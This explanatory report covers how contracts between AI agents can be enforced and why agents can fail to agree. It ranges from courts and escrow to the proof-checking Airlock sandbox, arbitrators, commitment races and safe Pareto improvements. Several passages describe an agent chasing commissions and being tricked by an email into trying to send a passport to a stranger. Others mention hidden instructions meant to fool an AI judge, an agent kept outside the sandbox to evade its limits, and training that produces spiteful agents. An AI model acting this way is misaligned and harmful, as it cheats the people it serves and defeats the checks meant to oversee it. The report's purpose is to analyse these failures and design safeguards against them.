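In the first section's data dilemma, an agent gains 1 by withholding its data, whatever its partner does. A penalty of 2 deters it only if p, the probability that a breach is penalised, is above one half. If the enforcer penalises 40% of breaches, the penalty must exceed 2.5, so no contract can deter an agent that has only 2 to lose.

Penalising honest agents by mistake weakens deterrence further. If this happens with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f)L > g. With p = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the penalty in the data dilemma must exceed 1.67 instead of 1.25. If the enforcer penalises honest and dishonest agents at the same rate, no penalty is large enough to deter dishonesty.

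### Whom an AI agent's signature binds

Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, explains that US law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, so they cannot own assets or be sued. A court has to attribute an agent's actions to a person or a company, even if neither the user nor the developer expected them.

The absence of a human at signing does not by itself invalidate a contract. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (2026) cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for US states, under which electronic agents can form contracts with each other even if no individual reviewed their actions or the terms. A 2024 model law from the UN's trade law commission applies the same principle to cross-border trade.

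Cases are harder when an agent agrees to something its owner would have refused. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) warns that courts will struggle to apply ideas such as assent, notice and intent to autonomous buyers and sellers. Agency law might still bind a company to the deal, for example if the company ratifies it by accepting it afterwards.

A court judgment therefore costs the owner money, and it deters the agent only if the agent cares about that. A trading agent that tries to maximise its owner's profit will count a likely judgment as a loss, but an agent whose only goal is to finish a task may ignore it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) argues that even giving an agent legal obligations of its own would not give it a reason to care about breaking them. The law can still influence which agent a company deploys, a choice similar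 to choosing which program to submit in a program game. It cannot deter a breach that the company neither intended nor foresaw, but it can compensate the victim.

A judgment is also worth no more than the assets the court can seize. In May 2026, an agent called Manfred, made by the company ClawBank, reportedly formed a US company with its own tax number, bank account and cryptocurrency wallet. A plaintiff can sue such a company, but if it holds $500 and can gain $800 by breaking a contract, even certain detection will not deter it unless the court can also seize its owner's assets. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has suggested creating a "non-human corporation" for businesses run by AI agents or robots, according to iProfesional's *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato* (2026). Judgments against such a corporation would have the same limit.

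Courts also refuse to uphold some agreements. Competition law in most countries makes price-fixing contracts void, so the three sellers in an earlier section could not sue a member that left their cartel. Courts don't enforce extortion threats either. Leskelä remarks that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draft a binding promise to kill the hostages if nobody pays. If courts are the only enforcers, the coalition value v(S) should include only what the members of S can achieve through lawful agreements.

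### Proving what the agents agreed

A court needs to know a contract's terms to enforce it. People who make a deal usually leave drafts and messages, but two agents that close thousands of deals a day may keep partial or conflicting records. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, and Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 to address this problem. Its founding contributors include Google, IBM and the payments company Circle.

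Under the protocol, a seller publishes its terms where agents can find them. A standard calculation turns the text into a short cryptographic fingerprint, which changes if any word is altered. Before committing, the buying agent retrieves the terms and checks that they match the fingerprint it was given. The fingerprint then goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its copy, so neither has to trust the other's records. The terms can also specify the governing law and how disputes will be settled.

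The American Arbitration Association states that the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable. The protocol provides evidence of the terms, but others must check whether the agents comply and penalize breaches. In the data dilemma, the fingerprint could prove that agent 2 had promised a usable dataset, but not that the file it sent was worthless.

The Legal Context Protocol's pre-launch *Level 4* specification lists several forms of enforcement that parties could add. It recommends escrow for valuable commitments and reputation systems for parties with a lasting relationship. For large numbers of small deals, it suggests checking delivery before payment, because a dispute afterwards would cost more than the deal is worth. A party has no reason to spend $500 to recover $20, so p is close to zero for such deals even where the law is clear. Larger deals can use arbitration. According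 to an earlier draft of the protocol, awards under the association's commercial rules are enforceable in over 170 countries under the New York Convention, a treaty on arbitration.

### Escrow and blockchain contracts

Escrow makes collection easier because a third party takes the money in advance. In the data dilemma, each company could deposit 2 and get it back only if its agent sends the data. This lets an anonymous agent make a credible promise, since the enforcer doesn't need to find the agent later.

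Deposits can be small if the agents choose their terms well. For the three agents with 85 to share, deposits of 2 each would be enough to deter a pair from leaving under the nucleolus division, because the pair would forfeit 4 to gain about 3.3.

A smart contract can hold the deposits without a human intermediary. It is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and it releases money according to rules the parties fixed in advance. But the program can act only on information that reaches the ledger, so it can confirm that a payment arrived but cannot check whether a dataset is usable or whether two of the three agents have started a private venture elsewhere.

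*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls the missing part an oracle, a source that reports outside facts to the program. It proposes an AI judge that reads the contract and the finished work and returns a verdict of pass or fail. The smart contract then pays or withholds payment automatically. Because the program always follows the verdict, it is only as reliable as the judge, and the judge's errors bring back the probabilities p and f.

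Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), also at Google DeepMind, describe a procedure for disputed work in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. The contractor deposits a stake before starting. The work counts as satisfactory unless the client objects within a fixed period and posts a matching bond. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. Errors discovered after the period ends damage the contractor's reputation.

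This saves money because most deals never reach a panel, but it depends on clients being willing to object. If a client would recover its payment of 10 by winning and lose a bond of 5 by losing, it should object only if its chance of winning is above one third. The bond discourages frivolous objections, but it also discourages justified ones if the panel is unreliable. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a dishonest contractor might hide instructions in its work that trick an AI judge into approving it.

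Subcontracting also complicates enforcement, because if agent A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C. Tomašev and colleagues would make B liable to A for the whole job and leave B to recover its losses from C. Sharma (2026), in *PACT*, a proposed technical standard, argues that existing specifications let agents prove their identity and move money but don't make them financially liable for work they fail to deliver. *PACT* would require every contract to state who is liable, and would carry that liability through the chain of subcontracts.

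In June 2026, ClawBank and the company Shodai announced a deal that combined legal and automatic enforcement. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian Contract* reports their account. A Ricardian contract, which Ian Grigg introduced in 1996, ties a legal text to machine-readable data. ClawBank's founder told its agents to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. The agents chose to trade a logo, negotiated the scope, price, deadline and acceptance terms, and signed electronically. They then linked the document to a Shodai smart contract with a single milestone.

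The deal shows that agents can complete the steps of making such a contract. It is a weak test of enforcement, because the companies reported no breach or dispute and ClawBank supplied the agents on both sides. The product was also a logo, and a smart contract cannot verify a logo's quality.

### Contracts that block the breach

Penalties do not deter an agent that doesn't care about losses, and compensation cannot undo every harm. Ciliberto and colleagues propose preventing breaches instead, by running the agent inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which controls every tool the agent can use. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof, which is easier than finding it, and blocks the action if the proof fails.

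In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels with a rating of at least 7, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and a fee of €300. The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays it a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so there is no valid proof that the booking meets the contract. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the system recorded the first answer. An email then tricks it into trying to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that too. When the bookings and visa are complete, the agency's agent proves this and collects the fee without the family's approval.

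Within its limits, this comes close to the binding agreements that cooperative game theory assumes. The agent cannot break the agreement, so g and L no longer matter. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for every agent, even a malicious one, and have checked their proofs with Lean. The parties still have to trust the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. They can check which software is running by remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware certifies the program it runs. This partly addresses the earlier worry that an agent might publish one program and run another.

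The system still depends on judgment. Somebody has to rate the hotels, and the parties agree in advance to treat a chosen AI model's rating as the truth. If that model is wrong, the Airlock enforces the wrong result. The Airlock also controls only what passes through it, so a seller could put one agent inside to honour a sales quota and use another agent outside to sell more. So far, Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out the system for one agent under one contract, but an agreement within a large coalition would have to cover many agents.

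### An arbitrator that the agents build

Leskelä suggests that AI systems could jointly fund an arbitrator if they remain too complicated for one another to understand and no existing institution can enforce their deals. The arbitrator would be a much more capable system that assesses whether each of them intends to keep its promises. If several agents of similar ability build it together and watch one another, none of them should be able to bias it secretly.

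The arbitrator could also punish agents that break their word, but Leskelä focuses on one that only verifies commitments. Agents with unusual goals might refuse to submit to an arbitrator that imposes its own laws, but accept one that lets them make credible promises when they want to. Leskelä hopes that its builders would also bar agents from using it for extortion, since most of them would expect to lose from extortion.

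Unlike a court, an arbitrator of this kind forecasts what an agent will do, so it can be wrong about an agent that later changes its mind. It may also need to be far more capable than the agents it assesses. Leskelä points out that a human could not predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that researchers still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

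This method does well on Leskelä's test of whether a method works with different kinds of AI, but it may be too expensive. In the data dilemma, a deal raises the pair's total payoff from 2 to 4, so the two agents together would pay the arbitrator at most 2. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as its clients became more capable. Leskelä suggests that the expense might be temporary. If the agents stop finding deals worth the fee, they may have already made the most valuable commitments.

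Human developers could build the arbitrator before the agents need it, or the agents could build it themselves. Leskelä also imagines that an agent with an unusual reputation for honesty might offer arbitration for profit. That agent would have its own interests, which would matter even more if the agents relied on one another for verification.

### Networks of trust and the Myerson value

Some pairs of agents will trust each other more easily than others. In Leskelä's example, A and B trust each other because they share many components, and B and C because they have dealt with each other before. A and C have nothing in common, but they can make a deal if B vouches for each to the other.

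B can charge for this. The Myerson value, which Roger Myerson proposed in 1977, measures how much a position in such a network is worth. It is the Shapley value of the game after an adjustment to the characteristic function. A coalition keeps its original value if its members can all reach one another through links within the coalition. Otherwise, its value is the sum of what its connected parts could earn separately.

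In the earlier example, A and B could earn 80 together, A and C 60, B and C 40, and all three 100. If A and C are linked only through B, the pair A and C is worth 0, because neither trusts the other without B, and the other values stay the same. B now adds 80 if it joins after A alone, 40 if it joins after C alone, 100 in each of the two orders where it joins last, and 0 in the two where it joins first. B's average contribution over the six orders is 320/6, or 53.3.

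| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three linked directly** | 43.3 | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| **A and C linked only through B** | 33.3 | 53.3 | 13.3 |
| **Only B and C linked** | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Myerson proved that this is the only rule under which each connected group divides exactly what it can earn, and adding or removing a link changes the payoffs of the two agents it joins by the same amount. If A and B lose their link, for example, each loses 33.3.

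A direct link between A and C would raise each of their payoffs by 10 and lower B's by 20. A and C would therefore pay an arbitrator up to 20 in total to verify their promises to each other, and B would pay up to 20 to stop them. The three agents together earn 100 either way, so the arbitrator would change only how they divide it. An intermediary such as B has a reason to keep its partners dependent on it, and perhaps to exaggerate how untrustworthy they are.

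Trust also becomes less reliable as it passes along a chain. If each link passes on a correct judgment 90% of the time, and any mistake makes the final judgment wrong, accuracy is 81% after two links and 73% after three. The latter is just below the 75% that agents need to sustain cooperation in the data dilemma by judging their partners. Leskelä accepts that this sketch is far from a practical system.

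*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a practical form of enforcement for commercial agents. A marketplace could give a seller's agent a signed digital credential that records a completed deal, and a future buyer could check the signature and decide whether to trust that marketplace. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, or forbid deals with unregistered agents.

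The sanction here is the loss of a reputation, so an agent that can start again under a new name loses only what it takes to build another. For schemes that give each person an allocation, the 2025 paper therefore suggests requiring proof that a unique human is behind an account. Reputation is an even weaker safeguard when the stakes rise over time because, as Leskelä notes, an agent that plans far ahead may behave honestly in small deals whether or not it intends to cheat in a large one.

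### Whether an enforcer can stay stronger than the parties

An enforcer must be stronger than any coalition that could gain by defying it. A penalty that deters A and B separately may not deter them together if they can jointly hide their assets or overpower whoever comes to collect. The enforcer must also gain more from staying honest than from corruption. If an arbitrator expects future fees worth 1,000, a party that would gain 5,000 from a false verdict can afford to bribe it, unless something else keeps it honest.

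AI agents are likely to need automatic enforcement because they make deals too quickly for people to supervise. In Tomašev and colleagues' 2025 proposal, AI overseers watch the market and flag suspicious activity, a second layer of software freezes accounts and collects evidence, and human experts decide only the most difficult cases. The whole system depends on records that cryptography protects from tampering. Escrow programs, credentials and remote attestation also rely on digital signatures, so an agent that could forge a signature might take a deposit without the program being able to detect a breach.

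On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, working independently with AI models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they were there from the start. A mechanism that seemed secure when two agents signed a contract can therefore prove insecure before the contract ends, even if nobody has changed its code.

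The statement does not show that any of the systems in this section has failed. It names no algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic curves, which the statement neither includes nor rules out. Three days earlier, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, had inferred from official US advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. This inference is informed, but the companies have not confirmed it.

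The findings also do not imply that attackers will stay ahead. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. AI can also find flaws before anybody relies on a system. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that one of its researchers had developed with the model Mythos Preview against HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The company had told HAWK's designers in June. Schemes that survive such attacks will deserve more confidence. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is just now choosing new ones.

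How much harm a weakness does depends on who finds it first and how quickly the enforcer can respond. A court can accept new kinds of evidence, and a company can replace its software. If nobody can alter a smart contract, that makes it binding, but it may also leave the contract unable to adopt new signatures. If two agents expect the contract's protection to fail before their agreement ends, the deposit will not deter a breach after it fails. They would have to finish the deal sooner, or give somebody the power to change the program and trust them not to misuse it.

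## Why agents can fail to agree even when agreements bind

If an enforcer works perfectly, agents can bind themselves to any deal they like, so it seems that capable AI agents would always reach efficient outcomes. They could replace any inefficient outcome with a contract that some of them preferred and none opposed, and they would have no reason to stop improving the contract until it was efficient. Coase's claim about parties who can bargain without cost rests on this reasoning. Okada (2014), in *Cooperation and Institution in Games*, calls the conclusion the efficiency principle and notes that many economists accept it for rational agents with no private information and no bargaining costs.

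The argument that agents will reach agreement depends on more than enforceable contracts. It also assumes that the agents know one another's payoffs, that bargaining takes no time or resources, that the agents settle on the same division of the gains, and that no agent can bind itself on its own before the talks begin. Any of these conditions can fail even if every contract binds.

### A die roll instead of a war

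Dai illustrated the benefit of enforcement using two countries, A and B. Both know that A would conquer B in a war with probability 0.9, and that fighting would cost each side $1 trillion. With an enforceable agreement, they could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B unless the roll is ten. Each country's chances stay the same, and each saves $1 trillion.

Without enforcement, A attacks anyway if it loses the roll. Its chance of conquering B is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B does better by refusing to roll. Paying B to accept a takeover has the same problem, because A could take the payment back once in control.

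Suppose that B's territory is worth $20 trillion to whoever holds it, that A would win a war for it with 90% probability, and that war would cost each side $1 trillion. On average, war gives A 18 − 1 = $17 trillion and B 2 − 1 = $1 trillion, so both countries prefer any division that gives A between $17 trillion and $19 trillion. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) calls this interval the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p, and war costs A and B fractions c₁ and c₂ of the prize, A's share in this range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂. The range exists whenever war is costly, unless the parties like to gamble or cannot divide the prize. A good chance of winning therefore can't explain a war by itself. An explanation must also show why the parties fail to find or keep a deal that both prefer to war.

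Fearon finds two convincing explanations. The first is a commitment problem, in which the parties can see a good deal but at least one would break it later. The die roll without enforcement is one example. Another is a rising power that cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, which gives its rival a reason to attack now. The second explanation is that the parties have private information and reasons to misrepresent it.

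Fearon also considers indivisible prizes, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less compelling because the parties could take turns, draw lots or pay each other. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over such prizes are really commitment problems. Dai's example fits this view, since the parties can divide the chances of winning by rolling a die if the loser has to honour the result.

Enforceable contracts remove commitment problems but leave private information in place.

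### What the parties do not know

Suppose that A and B can now sign binding contracts, but A does not know whether war would cost B 0.5 or 1.5 (in trillions, as before). A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. B would give up to 18.5 to avoid a war that would cost it 0.5, and up to 19.5 to avoid one that would cost it 1.5.

A can demand 18.5 and certainly get it, or demand 19.5 and risk a war that would give it 17. The larger demand is better for A if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that B's cost is 1.5. If A puts the chance at 70%, it demands 19.5 and accepts a 30% risk of war. War can therefore happen even though nobody breaks a promise and there is a deal that both sides would prefer to war.

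B could tell A that its cost is low, but A would learn nothing, because B would say so whether or not it was true. An AI agent negotiating a price has the same reason to exaggerate how easily it could manage without the deal.

Fearon uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50 percent, provided it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. Sharing this intelligence might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan announced. States also rarely reveal their war plans, because an enemy that knows a plan can prepare for it. Mobilising troops is more convincing than talk, because a country unwilling to fight would hesitate to do it, but mobilising can also make war more likely.

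### What the best bargaining procedure can achieve

A better procedure than a take-it-or-leave-it demand can reduce the losses from private information, but it usually cannot remove them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller with one indivisible object and a single buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other. The two values are independent, their ranges overlap, and every value within each range is possible. Either party can decline to take part if it expects to lose. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, under these conditions, no procedure leads to a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider provides a subsidy.

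Suppose that one AI agent is selling another an exclusive licence to a dataset, and that each agent's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale took place, a buyer with value *v* would buy with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's value is lower. The buyer could pretend to have a slightly different value, and a procedure that removes any gain from pretending must let the buyer's expected gain grow at the rate *v* as *v* rises. This gives the buyer at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values of *v*. For the same reason, the seller also needs an average of 1/6. But the worthwhile sales create an average gain of only 1/6 in total, so an outsider would have to contribute another 1/6 on average.

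In the best procedure without a subsidy, both agents name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average of the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. For example, a seller with a value of 0.5 asks for about 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55, so they miss a deal that would have gained them 0.2.

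*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) gives the average gain from this rule as 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. The agents complete only 56% of the worthwhile sales, but the ones they miss are the least valuable. A fixed price of 1/2, which each agent can only accept or reject, achieves 75% of the possible gain. More generally, if both agents' values come from the same distribution, a fixed price equal to that distribution's mean always achieves at least half of the possible gain.

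More rounds of bargaining would not help, because the theorem covers every possible procedure. Stronger enforcement would not help either, because Myerson and Satterthwaite already assume that the parties carry out whatever the procedure decides. *Commitment via Third-Party Contracts in Bilateral Trade* (Basford, Condorelli and Kasyap, 2026) studies a seller who can also sign a binding contract with a third party before the buyer makes an offer. The contract lets the seller commit to how it will respond, but the buyer and seller can still achieve only what a direct trading procedure could.

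The theorem depends on the range of possible values. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale.

### Revealing information on conditions

Agents that can prove what they know may avoid these losses. If B's war cost is low, B would want to show A the evidence. A would then take silence as a sign that the cost is high, so A would learn the truth either way. Economists call this unravelling.

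Unravelling can fail if the evidence an agent would disclose also reveals a weakness that others can exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that has a strong army but also a weak point in one of two places. Foreign inspectors assessing the army would also find the weak point, and their government could then profit from a sneak attack. The country may therefore keep the inspectors out and end up in a war that proof of its strength would have prevented.

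In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, agents reveal information only to partners that have committed to using it in an agreed way. Each agent submits a device that can read the other agents' devices. If all the devices are the agreed ones, the agents reveal their private information to one another and carry out a joint plan. If one agent submits a different device, the others tell it nothing, share what they know among themselves and punish it.

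They prove that agents with such devices can sustain any reachable outcome, including efficient ones, in which each agent expects at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. The seller and buyer with values of 0.5 and 0.7 could reveal those values and trade at 0.6. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule this out, because neither agent can pretend to have a different value. An agent can only refuse to reveal its value, and then no trade happens.

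The result depends on strong assumptions. The agents must be able to prove their private information, make their disclosures and actions depend on one another's commitments, and share a source of random numbers. They must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of private information is. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton judged that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the necessary transparency and power to commit.

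They also show how programs could serve as the devices. To do this, they extend Oesterheld's method, in which programs simulate one another and sometimes cooperate unconditionally. If the programs cooperate unconditionally with probability 1% at each step, an agent can gain at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff by submitting a different program.

In practice, an agent's code may contain the information it wants to keep private. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment, where the copies read one another's full code and report only what the agents have agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

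### When bargaining has a price

Bargaining costs can prevent a deal that is worth more than those costs. In the first section's data dilemma, an agreement adds 2 to the agents' total payoff, or 1 each if they split the gain equally. Suppose that agent 1 must spend 1.2 on inspecting agent 2's systems before they can negotiate. The deal would still add 0.8 overall. But once agent 1 has spent the 1.2, agent 2 has no reason to accept a smaller share because of it. Agent 1 therefore expects to spend 1.2 to gain 1, so it never starts. A contract to share the cost would solve this, but the agents would have to negotiate that contract too.

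Delay can also make agents worse off, and whether they delay depends on the bargaining rules. In the coalition bargaining Ray analysed, the first agent to refuse an offer makes the next one, which encourages agents to hold out. In Okada's model, each proposer is picked at random, so an agent that refuses an offer may be left out of the next one. Agents therefore settle for less and reach an agreement in the first round.

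Okada's rule removes the delay, but agents can still exclude one another. Patient agents are certain to all sign one agreement and share equally only if no smaller coalition earns more per member, the same condition as in Ray's model.

Okada also discusses a free-rider problem that arises before any bargaining. Each agent benefits from an enforcement institution but would rather the others paid for it, so agents that would keep every contract under an enforcer might never set one up.

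### Binding offers that only one side makes

Some binding commitments need only one party's consent. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study agents that can make binding offers to pay one another amounts that depend on what each of them does. The agents know all the payoffs and can make these offers at no cost, yet the outcome can be inefficient.

In one example, two agents can each contribute to something that both will use. Contributing costs an agent 5. The result is worth 4 to each agent if one contributes and 7 to each if both do.

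| | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Agent 1 does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without payments neither agent contributes. If each promises to pay the other agent 2 for contributing, then contributing is at least as good as not contributing, whatever the other does, so the promises seem to solve the problem.

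But while agent 2's offer stands, agent 1 can do better by instead promising to pay 1.1 to agent 2 for every contribution, including agent 1's own.

| | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Agent 1 does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 has in effect fined itself for contributing, so agent 2 can be sure that agent 1 won't contribute. Agent 2 then gets 0.1 by contributing and nothing otherwise, so it contributes alone. Agent 1 ends up with 2.9 instead of the 2 it would get if both contributed. Agent 2 could do the same. Jackson and Wilkie show that cooperation survives only if it gives each agent at least what it could get as the only one making offers. Here each agent would need 3, or 6 in total, but cooperation produces only 4.

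The failure depends on the exact payoffs. In the data dilemma, the same trick gets either agent at most 2, which each already gets by cooperating, so one-sided offers can sustain cooperation.

One-sided offers can also disrupt cooperation that would be stable without them. Suppose two agents must choose the same data format to get anything. One format gives them 2 each, a second gives 3 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2, and a third does the reverse. Both agents choosing the first format is an efficient equilibrium. But each agent could make binding offers that commit it to its own favourite format and pay the other a tiny amount to follow. Each could get almost 3 this way, so the agreement on 2 each no longer holds.

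A contract that needs both signatures avoids the problem if it forbids any further offers between the agents. A third party that holds deposits can also make cooperation possible in the contribution example. With three or more agents, it is harder for one agent to cancel another's commitment, so one-sided offers can sustain any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game. Groups of agents that coordinate their offers could recreate the problem. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two agents achieve more of a certain kind of efficiency when they take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

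### Signing an inefficient agreement

Requiring everyone to sign does not guarantee an efficient contract either. In *Negotiated Binding Agreements* (Gavan, 2025), each agent repeatedly proposes an action for itself. If all the agents repeat their proposals in the next round, those actions become binding. The agents know all the payoffs and lose nothing by waiting. They may propose only actions they would accept as part of some final agreement, which rules out empty threats.

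Two agents in the data dilemma could use this procedure to sign a binding agreement to withhold their data. If each expects the other to keep proposing to withhold, whatever happens, neither can gain by proposing to send, because the other will not agree to send in return. They could also agree to both send their data, but nothing in the procedure makes them choose that agreement.

For two agents, Gavan works out exactly which agreements are possible. Each agent has a punishment agreement, which is the worst agreement the other could make it accept. In that agreement, the agent's action must be its best response to the other's action, and neither agent may prefer its own punishment agreement to the other's. Any outcome that gives each agent at least as much as its own punishment agreement can become the final agreement.

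The result can be worse for both agents than having no contract. In the market from an earlier section, the price is 12 minus the number of units sold. Suppose it has two sellers, and producing a unit costs 2 for seller 1 and nothing for seller 2. If they compete, seller 1 earns about 7.1 and seller 2 about 21.8. Under Gavan's rules, they could agree that seller 1 sells 8 units and seller 2 sells 2, which would earn them only 0 and 4.

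Gavan's sellers cannot walk away and compete. If they never agree, their payoffs depend on the proposals they keep making. Sellers who could walk away would reject this agreement, but Gavan reports that inefficient agreements remain possible even when agents have an outside option. Side payments do not rule out inefficient agreements either.

The result shows what can happen, not what usually will. It assumes that agents learn nothing from a better proposal, but two AI agents that both understood they were stuck would have good reason to treat an offer to cooperate as sincere. Gavan also considers groups that can change their negotiating strategies together, which can restore efficiency but leaves some games with no stable agreement.

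### Racing to commit

An agent can also bind itself to a demand before negotiations start. Suppose two agents have 10 hours of computing time to divide. Each can wait and negotiate, or commit to accepting no less than 8 hours. If both commit, they cannot agree and neither gets anything.

| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Agent 1 commits** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

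An agent that knows the other has committed does best to wait and take 2, so each wants to commit first and make sure the other knows. It may even want to commit before finding out what the other has done, because knowing could make it give in. This is called a commitment race. Faster and more reliable ways of committing make it more dangerous.

If the agents decide without seeing each other's choice, an agent does better by committing if it thinks the other is less than 60% likely to commit. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to commit, both commit and get nothing. In the equilibrium where each commits with 60% probability, both commit 36% of the time, and they average 3.2 hours each instead of 5.

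Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* treats such clashes as a third cause of conflict between rational agents, alongside Fearon's two. AGIs (artificial general intelligences) are AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. Clifton argues that agents who can make credible commitments and disclose information still face this problem, because they must sometimes commit while unsure what others will commit to.

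Different ideas of fairness can cause the same kind of clash without a race, for example when two agents' developers have chosen different bargaining solutions. People also reject enforceable deals that game theory predicts they will accept. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* reports a laboratory experiment in which binding side payments reduced conflict, but 30% of the people who received binding offers rejected them.

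Agents could limit the damage by making their commitments conditional. Clifton suggests a hierarchy in which agents whose demands conflict move to a second round of bargaining, then to a third if the second fails, and so on. But they could also commit to incompatible demands in the later rounds.

### Making a clash less costly

Oesterheld and Conitzer's safe Pareto improvements offer a partial remedy. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe one does this no matter how the negotiations go, so the agents' owners don't need to predict the result or agree on what is fair.

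Suppose the two agents' owners agree that a clash will waste only 4 of the 10 hours instead of all of them, and that the agents will split the other 6 equally. The owners also instruct the agents to negotiate exactly as they would if a clash still left them with nothing. The agents then clash as often as before, but each gets 3 hours when they do. In the equilibrium above, this raises each agent's average from 3.2 hours to 4.28.

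The second instruction is essential. If the agents took the milder outcome into account, each would do better by committing, no matter what the other did. Both would therefore commit, clash every time and average 3 hours, less than before the change. So each side needs proof that the other's agent will not bargain more aggressively. Clifton notes that the published version of the idea relies on strong abilities to commit and disclose.

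A related proposal, surrogate goals, applies the idea to threats. A developer could give an AI an extra goal, such as preventing others from simulating clouds, and train it to respond to threats against that goal as it would to threats against what its owner values. Someone who wanted to extort something from the AI could then threaten to simulate clouds. If the threat failed and they carried it out, no real harm would follow.

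These methods reduce the losses from failed bargaining but don't determine how the agents divide the gains. In the example, the agents still waste 4 hours whenever they clash, and a successful commitment gives one agent 8 hours and the other 2.

### Where conflict between AGIs might persist

Some AGIs might be able to inspect copies of one another or merge into a successor bound by a treaty. Clifton gives several reasons why conflict could continue anyway, including competitive pressure. If building a more transparent successor takes a long time, an AGI that stops to do it may fall dangerously far behind its rivals. Clifton thinks this is most likely early in a period when several AGIs are quickly becoming more capable.

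AI systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. They would then have much the same trouble as people do in verifying information about one another and making credible commitments.

Some limits may remain however capable the agents become. A complex civilisation of AGIs might have no simple description of how willing it is to fight, so others could find out only by running computationally demanding simulations of what it would do. They might also be unable to check that it had disclosed its real private information. Both obstacles would weaken the case for conditional disclosure.

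Clifton has so far assumed that agents want to avoid the costs of conflict, but some might care less about them. In the war between A and B, both sides prefer any division that gives A between 17 and 19. If each cared only about how far it finished ahead of the other, their equal war costs would cancel out and the range would shrink to 18 alone. Even a small disagreement about A's chances could then prevent a deal. Clifton warns that training could produce such spite if developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents. Under that kind of selection, an agent can gain by giving up some of its own score to lower a rival's by more.

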